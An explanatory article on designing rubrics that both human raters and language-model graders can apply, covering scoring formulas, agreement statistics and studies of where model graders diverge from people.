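# Writing rubrics that serve both human raters and model graders

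## What is a rubric, and who reads it?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, presentations and science projects. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to judge their models' answers, mostly on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice, research reports and explanations. A developer's rubric often has two kinds of reader. One is a human rater, who may be a crowd worker, a trained annotator or an expert such as a physician. The other is a model grader, a language model that applies the rubric to another model's response (papers also call it an LLM judge, an autorater or a verifier). The guideline author, the person or team who writes the rubric, may have written it for only one of these readers.

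### The parts of a rubric

ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for schoolteachers, lists three essential features of a rubric: evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy. A criterion is one requirement. Quality definitions describe what the work looks like at each level of a scale. A description or example that fixes the meaning of a level is called an anchor. The scoring strategy turns the separate judgments into a result, often by weighting some criteria more than others.

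Here is a short made-up rubric for a user's question to a chatbot: "I cooked rice last night. Can I still eat it?"

| Criterion | Weight | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the user to put cooked rice in the fridge within two hours | 5 | Met: "chill it within an hour or two". Unmet: "store it properly" |
| 2. Gives a time limit for keeping rice in the fridge | 3 | Met: "eat it within a day". Unmet: "don't keep it too long" |
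| 3. Claims that reheating makes rice safe after a night at room temperature | −4 | Met: "if you left it out, microwave it well". Unmet: "if you left it out, throw it away" |

Each criterion here has only two levels, met and unmet. Other rubrics use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for clarity, or unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with language models, supports all three kinds within one rubric. Some educators would call the rice example a checklist and keep the word "rubric" for tools that describe several levels of quality. The AI literature uses "rubric" for both.

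The rice rubric is analytic, because it produces a separate verdict on each criterion. A holistic rubric produces one overall score: "Rate the answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is accurate and complete and 1 could make someone ill." *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. An analytic rubric can also produce a holistic score. In one of the methods tested in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model grader receives the full list of criteria and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

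Rubrics also differ in scope. A general rubric covers a family of tasks, with criteria such as "the response contains correct information". A task-specific rubric, like the one for rice, fits a single question. The general rubric is easy to reuse, but a reader can apply it to the rice question only if they already know what information is correct. The task-specific rubric includes much of that knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues make this a design rule, saying that either a human annotator or an automated judge should be able to assess each item alone, without outside context or specialist knowledge.

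### What each reader brings

Human raters seldom work from the rubric alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes hiring contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and selecting them partly by how closely their rankings of model outputs, and their flags on sensitive text, matched the researchers' own. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends detailed instructions and instant guidance during labelling. Projects also run training sessions and write guidance for edge cases. But *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, warns that even after screening, annotators may agree poorly with one another or with the researchers.

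Still, human raters have more than the rubric's text to go on. Suppose a response to the rice question ends "eat it soon", and a rater has to decide whether that counts as a time limit. She can ask a supervisor, find out what colleagues decided last week, or rely on her own experience of kitchens. The standard the project actually applies then depends partly on the rubric and partly on the people.

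A model grader works from the prompt and what it learned in training. In its standard setup, Autorubric sends each criterion to the model in a separate call, and the model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a sentence or two of explanation. The guideline author can include a few graded examples in the prompt, which is the nearest equivalent of a training session for human raters. But the calls share no memory, so a decision about one borderline answer doesn't carry over to the next unless somebody adds it to the prompt. The model may well have learned more about food safety than a crowd worker has, but it lacks the local knowledge that was never written down.

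Even when models and human annotators both return the verdict "cannot assess", they tend to do so for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, observe that a model typically abstains because the response contains too little evidence, while a human annotator abstains because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. The same label can therefore indicate a fault in either the response or the rubric.

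People and models both use rubrics in three kinds of work. In labelling, people or models apply the rubric to a collection of responses, and their verdicts become data for training or testing. In validation, both grade the same responses under the same rubric, and developers compare the results to judge how far they can trust the model grader. When a rubric supplies the reward for training, people may write the criteria, but a model does nearly all the reading because so many verdicts are needed. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, assembled about 20,000 medical prompts, sampled 16 responses to each during training and used rubrics of 7 to 20 items. If the grader judges every item separately, one pass through the prompts takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts.

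This division of labour is recent. In 2022, the InstructGPT contractors ranked responses by overall quality, and their rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Any criteria were only in the contractors' instructions and in their heads. By 2023, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, OpenAI was using GPT-4 to check outputs against rules that people had written. Chen and colleagues place the shift from holistic judgments to explicit criteria in the same period, and the use of rubrics as large-scale training rewards in 2025 and 2026. Prompt-specific rubrics spread between these two developments, notably with HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. In the latest work, models also write and revise the rubrics.

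### From verdicts to a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It produces responses and receives a number, called the reward, for each one. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce responses like those with high rewards and less likely to produce ones like those with low rewards.

A rubric reward therefore has to combine a list of verdicts into one number. Suppose the policy answers the rice question, "Put rice in the fridge within two hours of cooking. If you left it out overnight, a few minutes in the microwave will make it safe." This answer meets criterion 1 but not criterion 2, and it makes the dangerous claim that criterion 3 describes. Even when the verdicts are this clear, the score depends on the formula that combines them.

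Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for AI research agents, add up the weights of the criteria that hold, negative ones included, and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the criterion holds, 0.5 if it holds in part and 0 if it does not. The rice answer scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8 = 0.125.

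Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for faults that the response avoids, and divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs removed:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The verdict $g_i$ is 1 or 0. The rice answer gets 5 for the first criterion, 0 for the second, and 0 for the third because it has the fault. Its score is 5 / (5 + 3 + 4) = 5/12 = 0.417, more than three times as high. Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic by phrasing faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving them positive weights.

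Autorubric follows the first formula but clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Four possible answers to the rice question show what these choices do:

| Answer | Sharma and colleagues | Autorubric | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 1 and 2, avoids the fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meets 1, commits the fault | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| Meets nothing, avoids the fault | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
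| Meets nothing, commits the fault | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, Sharma's and Mahmoud's formulas always rank responses to a single prompt in the same order. If $W_+$ is the total positive weight and $W_-$ the total negative weight without its sign, then $R = (W_+ S + W_-)/(W_+ + W_-)$, which only shifts and rescales the scores. Across prompts, the two formulas can rank responses differently. Under Mahmoud's formula, an empty answer earns 0.333 on this rubric but would earn 0 on one without negative criteria. Average scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same formula. Clipping gives an empty answer and a dangerous one the same score, so training on that reward cannot move the policy from the dangerous answer toward the empty one.

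Negative criteria are also easy to misread. "Met" is a bad result on criterion 3 but a good one on the other two, so a grader who takes "met" to mean "did well" will reverse the verdict on criterion 3.

### Measuring agreement

Whether a rubric works for both readers is partly a question of how often they reach the same verdicts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders concur. Suppose a human rater and a model grader each give 100 verdicts:

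| | Model: pass | Model: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: pass** | 72 | 8 |
| **Human: fail** | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 items, or 84%. But each passes 80% of the items, and two graders who pass most items will often agree by accident. If they chose verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

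Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.50$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A model that passed every item would still agree with this human on 80% of the items, but its kappa would be 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model graders, calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". In the table above, that gap is 0.34.

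Raw agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports with Autorubric, the models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, fewer than in the made-up table, yet kappa was slightly higher at 0.53. Those figures imply that chance agreement was only about 54%, so the same raw agreement would have been harder to reach by accident. When one answer is rare, a low kappa is weak evidence that the graders are confused. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846.

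Macro F1 starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict. With the human verdicts as the reference, precision for "pass" is the share of the model's passes that the human also passed, 72 of 80. Recall is the share of the human's passes that the model also passed, again 72 of 80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low, and here it is 0.90. For "fail", precision and recall are both 12 of 20, so F1 is 0.60. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.75. Because the rare verdict counts as much as the common one, the model that passes everything drops to 0.44.

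Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it is also about 0.50. Its advantage is that it works with any number of graders, allows missing scores and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a wide one. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-policy chatbot from 0 to 2 for correctness. They gave identical scores on only 55.8% of items, but often differed by a single step, and alpha was 0.687. A version of kappa for several raters was lower because it gave no partial credit for adjacent scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the convention that an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

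Rank correlation, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, measures how closely two graders agree on the order of responses. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If a human gives four essays 5, 4, 3 and 2 and a model gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, rank correlation is perfect but raw agreement is zero. *BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal reasoning, reports several statistics because a grader that is always too strict can correlate highly with people and still fail candidates whom people would pass. Rank correlation adds much less on pass/fail verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch show in *Agreement Metrics* that Spearman's, Kendall's and Pearson's coefficients are all equal there, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one.

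None of these figures shows which grader is more lenient. If all 16 disagreements in the table ran in one direction, raw agreement would still be 84% and kappa would be 0.52, whether the model was too generous or too harsh. Telling the two cases apart requires the table itself or both precision and recall.

Pooling verdicts across criteria can also hide poor agreement on a hard, rare criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy, common criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rare one with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two criteria's kappas gives 0.55. Agreement also depends on whose verdicts are compared. Human-model agreement compares a model's verdicts with people's, while inter-grader agreement compares several models' verdicts with one another. Models that share a misreading of a criterion will have high inter-grader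 agreement on it but low human-model agreement.

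## Do guidelines written for people work for a model unchanged?

A fair test would give people and a model the same guidelines and the same responses to rate, and would also measure how closely people agree with one another. Without that measurement, low agreement between the model and people is hard to interpret, because the model may be misreading the guidelines or people may disagree with one another just as much. Few studies meet all three conditions. Researchers often reword the guidelines before giving them to a model, and human raters often get training in addition to the written guidelines.

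### Two early tests with long guidelines

Search companies pay people to label how relevant a web page is to a query, and had long guidelines for these raters well before chatbots existed. Google's run to more than 170 pages. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested whether GPT-4 could do this labelling for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their first test used 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC-Robust 2004, a public collection. The trained assessors who labelled the documents had also written the queries, so they knew exactly what each query meant.

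Thomas and colleagues gave the model nearly the same text that the assessors had. They cut a passage about labelling consistently and some material about the assessors' past experience. They made 32 versions of the prompt by switching five features on or off in every combination. One of these features was telling the model that it was a "search quality rater".

The plainest version reached a kappa of 0.38 with the assessors, and adding the assessors' own notes on what each query was looking for left it at 0.37. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before the overall label raised it to 0.60, and combining that request with the notes gave the best result, 0.64. Two groups of trained assessors who labelled other TREC documents had a kappa of 0.52. So the human instructions did fairly badly on their own, but asking for two intermediate scores, which added nothing to the definition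 of relevance, raised the model's agreement with the assessors above the agreement between those two groups.

Small changes of wording also mattered, in ways that would have been hard to predict. Thomas and colleagues wrote 42 paraphrases of their best prompt, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the better paraphrases replaced "highly relevant, very helpful for this query" with "great match", which most people would probably treat as the same instruction. A single score for "the guidelines" therefore reflects one wording, and another wording could score quite differently. Choosing the best paraphrase required human labels, but the choice carried over to new documents. When the researchers picked the best paraphrase on half of the documents, it beat the original on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

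At Bing, the best prompt was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at predicting what real searchers preferred, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than those workers. This is a strong result, but because the prompt was selected through private experiments, it is weak evidence about whether guidelines written for people work for a model unchanged.

Political scientists use a similar document, the codebook, which defines the categories that human coders apply to news stories or party manifestos. Codebooks are a hard test for a model because they can give an ordinary word a special meaning. One project that counts protests in the United States includes rallies in support of a person, while another coding scheme excludes them from its "protest" category. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will misclassify these rallies under one of the two schemes.

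In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave small open models three codebooks almost exactly as written, adding only the word "Label:" before category names. They measured weighted F1, an average of the categories' F1 scores that counts common categories more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.55 on political violence in Pakistan, 0.48 on US protests and 0.21 on party manifestos, whose codebook has 142 categories. Reorganising each entry into a definition, clarifications and any examples the codebook had raised the US protest score to 0.61 but hardly changed the other two.

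Further tests suggested that the models were often ignoring the definitions. Their accuracy fell when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with labels such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names around while keeping the definitions where they were. The models also did badly when the researchers noted that a category did not apply to any document mentioning an elephant, then added a mention of one to some documents. One model filed a passage on education funding under "welfare", although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

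Training on human-coded examples helped a great deal. It raised the score of Mistral-7B, the other small model, from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistan data. Both models are far weaker than current graders, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. The elephant test is still useful because it shows whether a grader is applying the written definition or a meaning it already associates with the category.

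### A case where the human rubric worked

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, came closer to a fair test. It compared model graders with experts on 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 596 responses to harmful requests, and the logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest method put the experts' rubric, unchanged, into one prompt. A few non-experts also graded the essays and biology answers using the same rubric, plus an instruction not to use outside resources.

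The measure was normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between a grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 0.134, less than one level on the six-level scale. This was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' error, a statistically significant difference, even though the non-experts had completed a training module and the model had only the text. On biology, the model's error was 1.5 points lower, which could easily be chance. The comparison with people is rough because each task had only three non-experts.

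Dev and colleagues also had a model rewrite each rubric for use by a model grader, with clearer rules, an expert persona and worked examples. GPT-4.1's errors under the two versions were as follows:

| Task | Experts' rubric | Rubric rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 |
| DNA-ordering agents | 0.038 | 0.133 |

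The rewriting never helped much and twice made the results much worse. On the harmful requests, four of the five models tested had almost the same error, 0.436 or 0.437, so the rewritten rubric probably pushed them toward the same verdicts. This is evidence against only one automated way of rewriting, and careful editing by people may do better. Still, it counts against the assumption that a rubric written for people must be rewritten before a model can use it.

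### One grader, three different tasks

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) kept the grader and the style of rubric fixed while the task changed. Their paper, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, is mainly about how expectations affect people's opinions of chatbots. To measure the quality of what people and chatbots produced together, they had GPT-5 score three kinds of work: images meant to match a target picture, messages to a recruiter, and funny phrases built from a set of initials. Each task had four criteria, scored from 1 to 5. Three members of their lab then scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubrics.

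GPT-5's correlation with the average of the three raters was 0.575 for images, 0.171 for messages and 0.156 for the phrases. The average correlation between two raters was 0.387 for images, 0.280 for messages and 0.226 for the phrases. Averaged over the three tasks, the correlations are almost equal (0.301 for the model and 0.298 for people), and Morabito and colleagues conclude that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

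That comparison flatters the model. Averaging three raters removes some of their individual noise, so it is easier to correlate with the average than with one person. If raters correlate with one another at $r$, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of the other three at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}$$

The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it gives a fairer target:

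| Task | Between two raters | Expected for a fourth rater | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an image | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Message to a recruiter | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Funny phrase | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

By this measure, the model did slightly better than another person would on images, and about half as well as another person on the other two tasks. With 54 submissions, each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.2, so no single gap is reliable. The pattern is still plausible, because the image task has a target to check against, while persuasiveness and humour depend on the reader's taste.

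GPT-5 and the human raters also saw different material. The raters saw only the message, while GPT-5's prompt also contained the instructions that participants had received and, for the recruiter task, the job advertisement. The prompt therefore included the requirement to sign the message "J. Doe", and GPT-5 may have marked down messages that a rater found perfectly good.

### Nine panels, one shared difference

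The largest of these tests has the most complicated wording. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took 5,003 response-criterion pairs with human judgments from seven public benchmarks and grouped them into nine panels. Two panels, on chemistry answers and health advice, have only met-or-unmet criteria. The other seven use ordered levels for most criteria and cover essays by English learners (ELLIPSE), chatbot turns and whole conversations (FED), assistant replies (HelpSteer2), long answers to everyday questions (LFQA) and dialogue replies from two collections (USR).

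Three language models graded every pair: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, also graded every pair. They return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no explanation. The study's main purpose was to test whether the cheaper decision models could replace the language models.

All the graders read the same criteria, with no examples and no tuning. On the seven panels with ordered levels, the human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the graders read slightly different versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had prepared. They turned FED's questions into statements, paraphrased HelpSteer2's levels and took LFQA's levels from a prompt that the benchmark's creators had written for GPT-4. Only the ELLIPSE version kept the level descriptions from the raters' rubric, including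 the typing errors, and even there they added a sentence describing level 5 as "native-like facility".

The table below gives quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. The graders here are Jev and the three language models. The last column compares each rater with the average of the others.

| Panel | Between graders | Graders and human labels | One rater and the others |
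|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven panels, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This could happen even if they understood every criterion, because human labels are noisy and graders with less noise would agree more with one another. On four panels, the graders matched the human labels better than a single rater matched the other raters, though the comparison slightly favours the graders because their labels average one more rating than those used to assess the single rater.

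The direction of the errors is better evidence of a real difference. On six of the seven panels, all four model graders gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, at 0.77 to 1.28 levels on a five-level scale. About 0.23 of a level comes from how the researchers rounded the labels. In the human labels, 36.3% of the essay scores were at level 4 or 5, while no grader in this group gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels.

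The graders still ranked the essays reasonably well. Jev's rank correlation with the average of the two raters was 0.48, about the same as the correlation between the two raters. When Rao and Callison-Burch moved all of Jev's essay scores up by one level, exact matches with the labels rose from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% rate at which the two raters matched each other. The same shift brought the three language models' exact-match rates to between 46.8% and 59.6%. For these essays, the guidelines written for people conveyed much of what makes one essay better than another, but not where level 3 ends and level 4 begins.

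Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the rubric given to the model graders did not state. The ELLIPSE raters were trained and were scoring essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. They may have read "some errors in grammar and usage" as some errors for a learner. A model given only the rubric may compare the same essay with fluent writing, particularly after reading "native-like facility".

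The USR panels allow a cleaner comparison because the criterion for an engaging reply has the same wording in both collections. The graders scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters on PersonaChat, but at most 0.31 below on Topical-Chat. The PersonaChat raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings, and the Topical-Chat raters in 34.7%. Each group of raters seems to have judged a reply partly by comparison with the others in its collection.

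In some cases the graders seem to have followed the text more closely than the people did. LFQA's top level for factual accuracy is "entirely accurate". That was the human label for 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. One answer claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of its three human raters called it entirely accurate, but all the graders in Jev's group chose "partially accurate". On HelpSteer2, the labels for correctness correlate at 0.94 with the labels for overall helpfulness, so the raters may have been scoring something broader than correctness. So a model may match human labels poorly because it applied the rubric and the people did not. That is a failure only if the developer wants the standard people actually used rather than the written one.

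The evidence for unstated conventions is only suggestive. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the graders' errors and did not test adding example essays or restoring the raters' original instructions. On the six panels other than ELLIPSE, a convention that seems to be missing may be in those instructions. The researchers say their data cannot separate this explanation from others, such as over-literal reading, habits shared through training data or a reluctance to award top levels.

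The Decider also fits the account poorly. It was given the same ELLIPSE text with no examples, and in one of its two modes it gave the labelled score 51.0% of the time, almost as often as one rater matched the other. So the text was detailed enough for at least one model. The Decider's training data included some human ratings, including HelpSteer2's labels, which may have taught it how people tend to assign scores. Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain the result.

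The other graders did no better when the language models used high reasoning effort or when the researchers switched to a more expensive model from each company. In both cases, agreement between graders was still higher on all seven panels, and scores were still low on six. The more expensive models were not the companies' strongest, but the results give little reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

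### Which tasks transfer

Knowing that a task is essay grading isn't enough to predict whether a human rubric will work unchanged for a model. With the human rubric, RAND's graders had errors of only 0.12 to 0.14 of the scale on school essays, even though they were older models. On ELLIPSE, the average shortfall was 0.77 to 1.28 levels, or roughly 0.19 to 0.32 of the scale. One possible reason is that RAND's essays used a scoring guide for the SAT, a well-known American admissions test, so its standard may have appeared many times in the models' training data. Human raters may have learned the ELLIPSE standard mainly through rater training. Neither study tested this explanation.

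Guidelines written for people seem to work best for models when a criterion names something visible in the response. On HelpSteer2, agreement between the graders and the labels was 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity, the amount of detail in a reply, but at most 0.33 for the other three ordered criteria. On ELLIPSE, Jev and the language models were most accurate on cohesion, whose levels mention features such as transitional words. They were least accurate on grammar, whose levels differ only in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal".

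Models also do well at labelling concrete behaviours. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had three models mark whether a chatbot did things like claim to have a body or express empathy. A model and a person agreed about as much as two people did. The text had been changed for the models, though. In pilots, giving them examples of a behaviour made them report it too often, so the researchers kept only examples of what did not count.

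Guidelines written for people transfer much less reliably to a model when the standard depends on a comparison group, as with learners' grammar or engaging replies, or on taste, as with humour. The small models of 2024 also had trouble with special definitions of common words, so a project that relies on such definitions should test for this problem directly.

Whether the human rubric works unchanged also depends on what the scores are for. A developer who only needs to rank the ELLIPSE essays may be able to use it as it stands. But a developer who passes only the essays that the model scores at level 4 or above would fail nearly all the essays that people would pass, and would need a sample of human scores to notice.

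## Why do people and models read the same criterion differently?

The graders that scored ELLIPSE essays about a level too low still ranked them much as people did, so a model can pick up one part of a standard and miss another. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the term "criteria transfer" for the general problem of turning the standard people had in mind into a procedure a model can carry out. They describe three ways the transfer fails. The model may interpret the criteria differently from one prompt to the next, which they call rubric execution drift. It may give a score that nobody can trace to evidence in the response. It may also use the scale differently from people, for example by rarely awarding the top levels. Their remedy, RULERS, addresses all three together, so it is easier to follow after experiments that isolate single causes.

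### Drift in the reading

Most criteria leave some choices to the reader. A model grader makes those choices again on every call, and small things can change them. The simplest test is to send the same prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven graders on five benchmarks, using the setting that should make outputs most repeatable. The second score matched the first in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the grader and the benchmark.

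A model may also follow its own habits instead of the written rule. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because it matched the language of the user's prompt, which is usually good practice but broke the rubric's requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite kind of mistake by adding a requirement. It failed an answer that described the right filters because the answer had not explicitly called them a necessary safeguard. These hand-picked errors show what can go wrong in strong graders, but not how often.

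Graders also differ in how literally they read. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested rules for counsellors in support chats. Some rules had exceptions. For example, one did not apply if the client had asked for advice. In 36 test dialogues, the client only hinted at the situation an exception covered. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal wording in about 90% of its verdicts, while two Gemini models did so in about half. Neither reading is clearly wrong, because the rules did not specify whether a hint was enough.

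### Verdicts with the wrong polarity

One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) labels this criterion C31 and uses it in synthetic checks before the main experiment on rewriting rubrics. An imaginary user says which desk holds a document and asks where to collect it. The bad response asks which desk and which document. C31 states that a response that asks follow-up questions fails the first step, and that the grader should mark "criteria_met" as false if any step fails.

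Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail the first step. But it returned "true", explaining that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)". Haiku seems to have used "met" to mean that the unwanted behaviour was present. That reading is right for a criterion with a negative weight, such as the reheating criterion in the rice rubric, but wrong for C31, which makes avoiding the behaviour a condition for passing.

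Haiku's printed output also puts the verdict before the explanation, so the model may have chosen "true" before working through the steps. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, passed the same response without explanation. Two errors on one made-up item don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can give a correct explanation and still reach the wrong verdict.

Some developers try to prevent the error with extra instructions. The grading prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) warns that a criterion may describe something undesirable, in which case a good response should get "false". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, has several paragraphs on the same point.

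Han and Kim's study of counselling rules better shows how often wording alone changes a verdict. They wrote each rule in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, and did the same with conditions and exceptions. If a grader gives different verdicts on the two forms, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the test needs no human labels. On constructed dialogues, six low-cost graders changed their verdicts in 2.8% to 10.1% of pairs with English rules and 3.8% to 24.3% with Korean rules. Claude Opus 5.5, run with reasoning, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in English, but changed it in 3.5% of cases in Korean.

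One of the hardest rules was a Korean double negative: the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Haiku correctly identified that the counsellor had summarised, then returned "violated". Having graders explain their reasoning before giving a verdict raised the average kappa between different companies' models from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules, and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. The order of the output therefore matters, but it doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

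These figures depend on the paired wordings meaning the same thing. Claude wrote the wordings, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Han and Kim also had no human raters, so they could not tell how often people would misread the same double negative.

### Verdicts predictable from the rubric alone

A grader's verdict should depend on the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether it does. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, grade four chatbots' answers to HealthBench's medical questions. Then they trained classifiers to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion's text alone. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on "met" and on "unmet" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

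This result could arise simply because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If chatbots seldom state an exact dose, a classifier can learn that criteria about doses usually go unmet, even when the grader reads every answer carefully. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two more direct tests.

The first test kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response that satisfied the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In the remaining 44.4%, it gave the two responses the same verdict. Coin tosses would get both right in 25% of pairs, so Qwen did only somewhat better than chance.

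The second test kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues expected every verdict to flip, but only 16.8% did for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. The verdict was "violated" both times for 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. Qwen may simply have returned "violated" too often.

But some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct. For example, an answer that never mentions storage fails both "tells the user to refrigerate the rice" and its reversal, "tells the user to leave the rice out". Mistral-7B wrote the reversals, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but an answer can still fail both versions. The flip rates therefore probably exaggerate how often Qwen was wrong, though the first test suggests it was often wrong.

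I would not expect the percentages to carry over to current graders, which are far stronger than Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), newer graders applied a strict safety policy and then a lenient one. At least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. That figure excludes verdicts that stayed the same, so it cannot show whether enough verdicts changed. Putting the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe" also pushed GPT-5.4-mini and models from DeepSeek and Google towards "safe". Rerunning the reversal test with pairs of criteria in which exactly one can be true would be a better guide to how strong graders behave.

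### Numbers with meanings of their own

Unstated rater conventions explain some of the differences in how people and models use a scale, but the numbers themselves also seem to matter. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing scales, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", while leaving the criteria unchanged. They then subtracted the scores from 6 to convert them back. A grader that relies on the descriptions should give the same result either way, apart from its usual variation between runs of an identical prompt.

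The table shows how often each grader's score for a news summary stayed the same:

| Grader | Same scale, repeated | Scale reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

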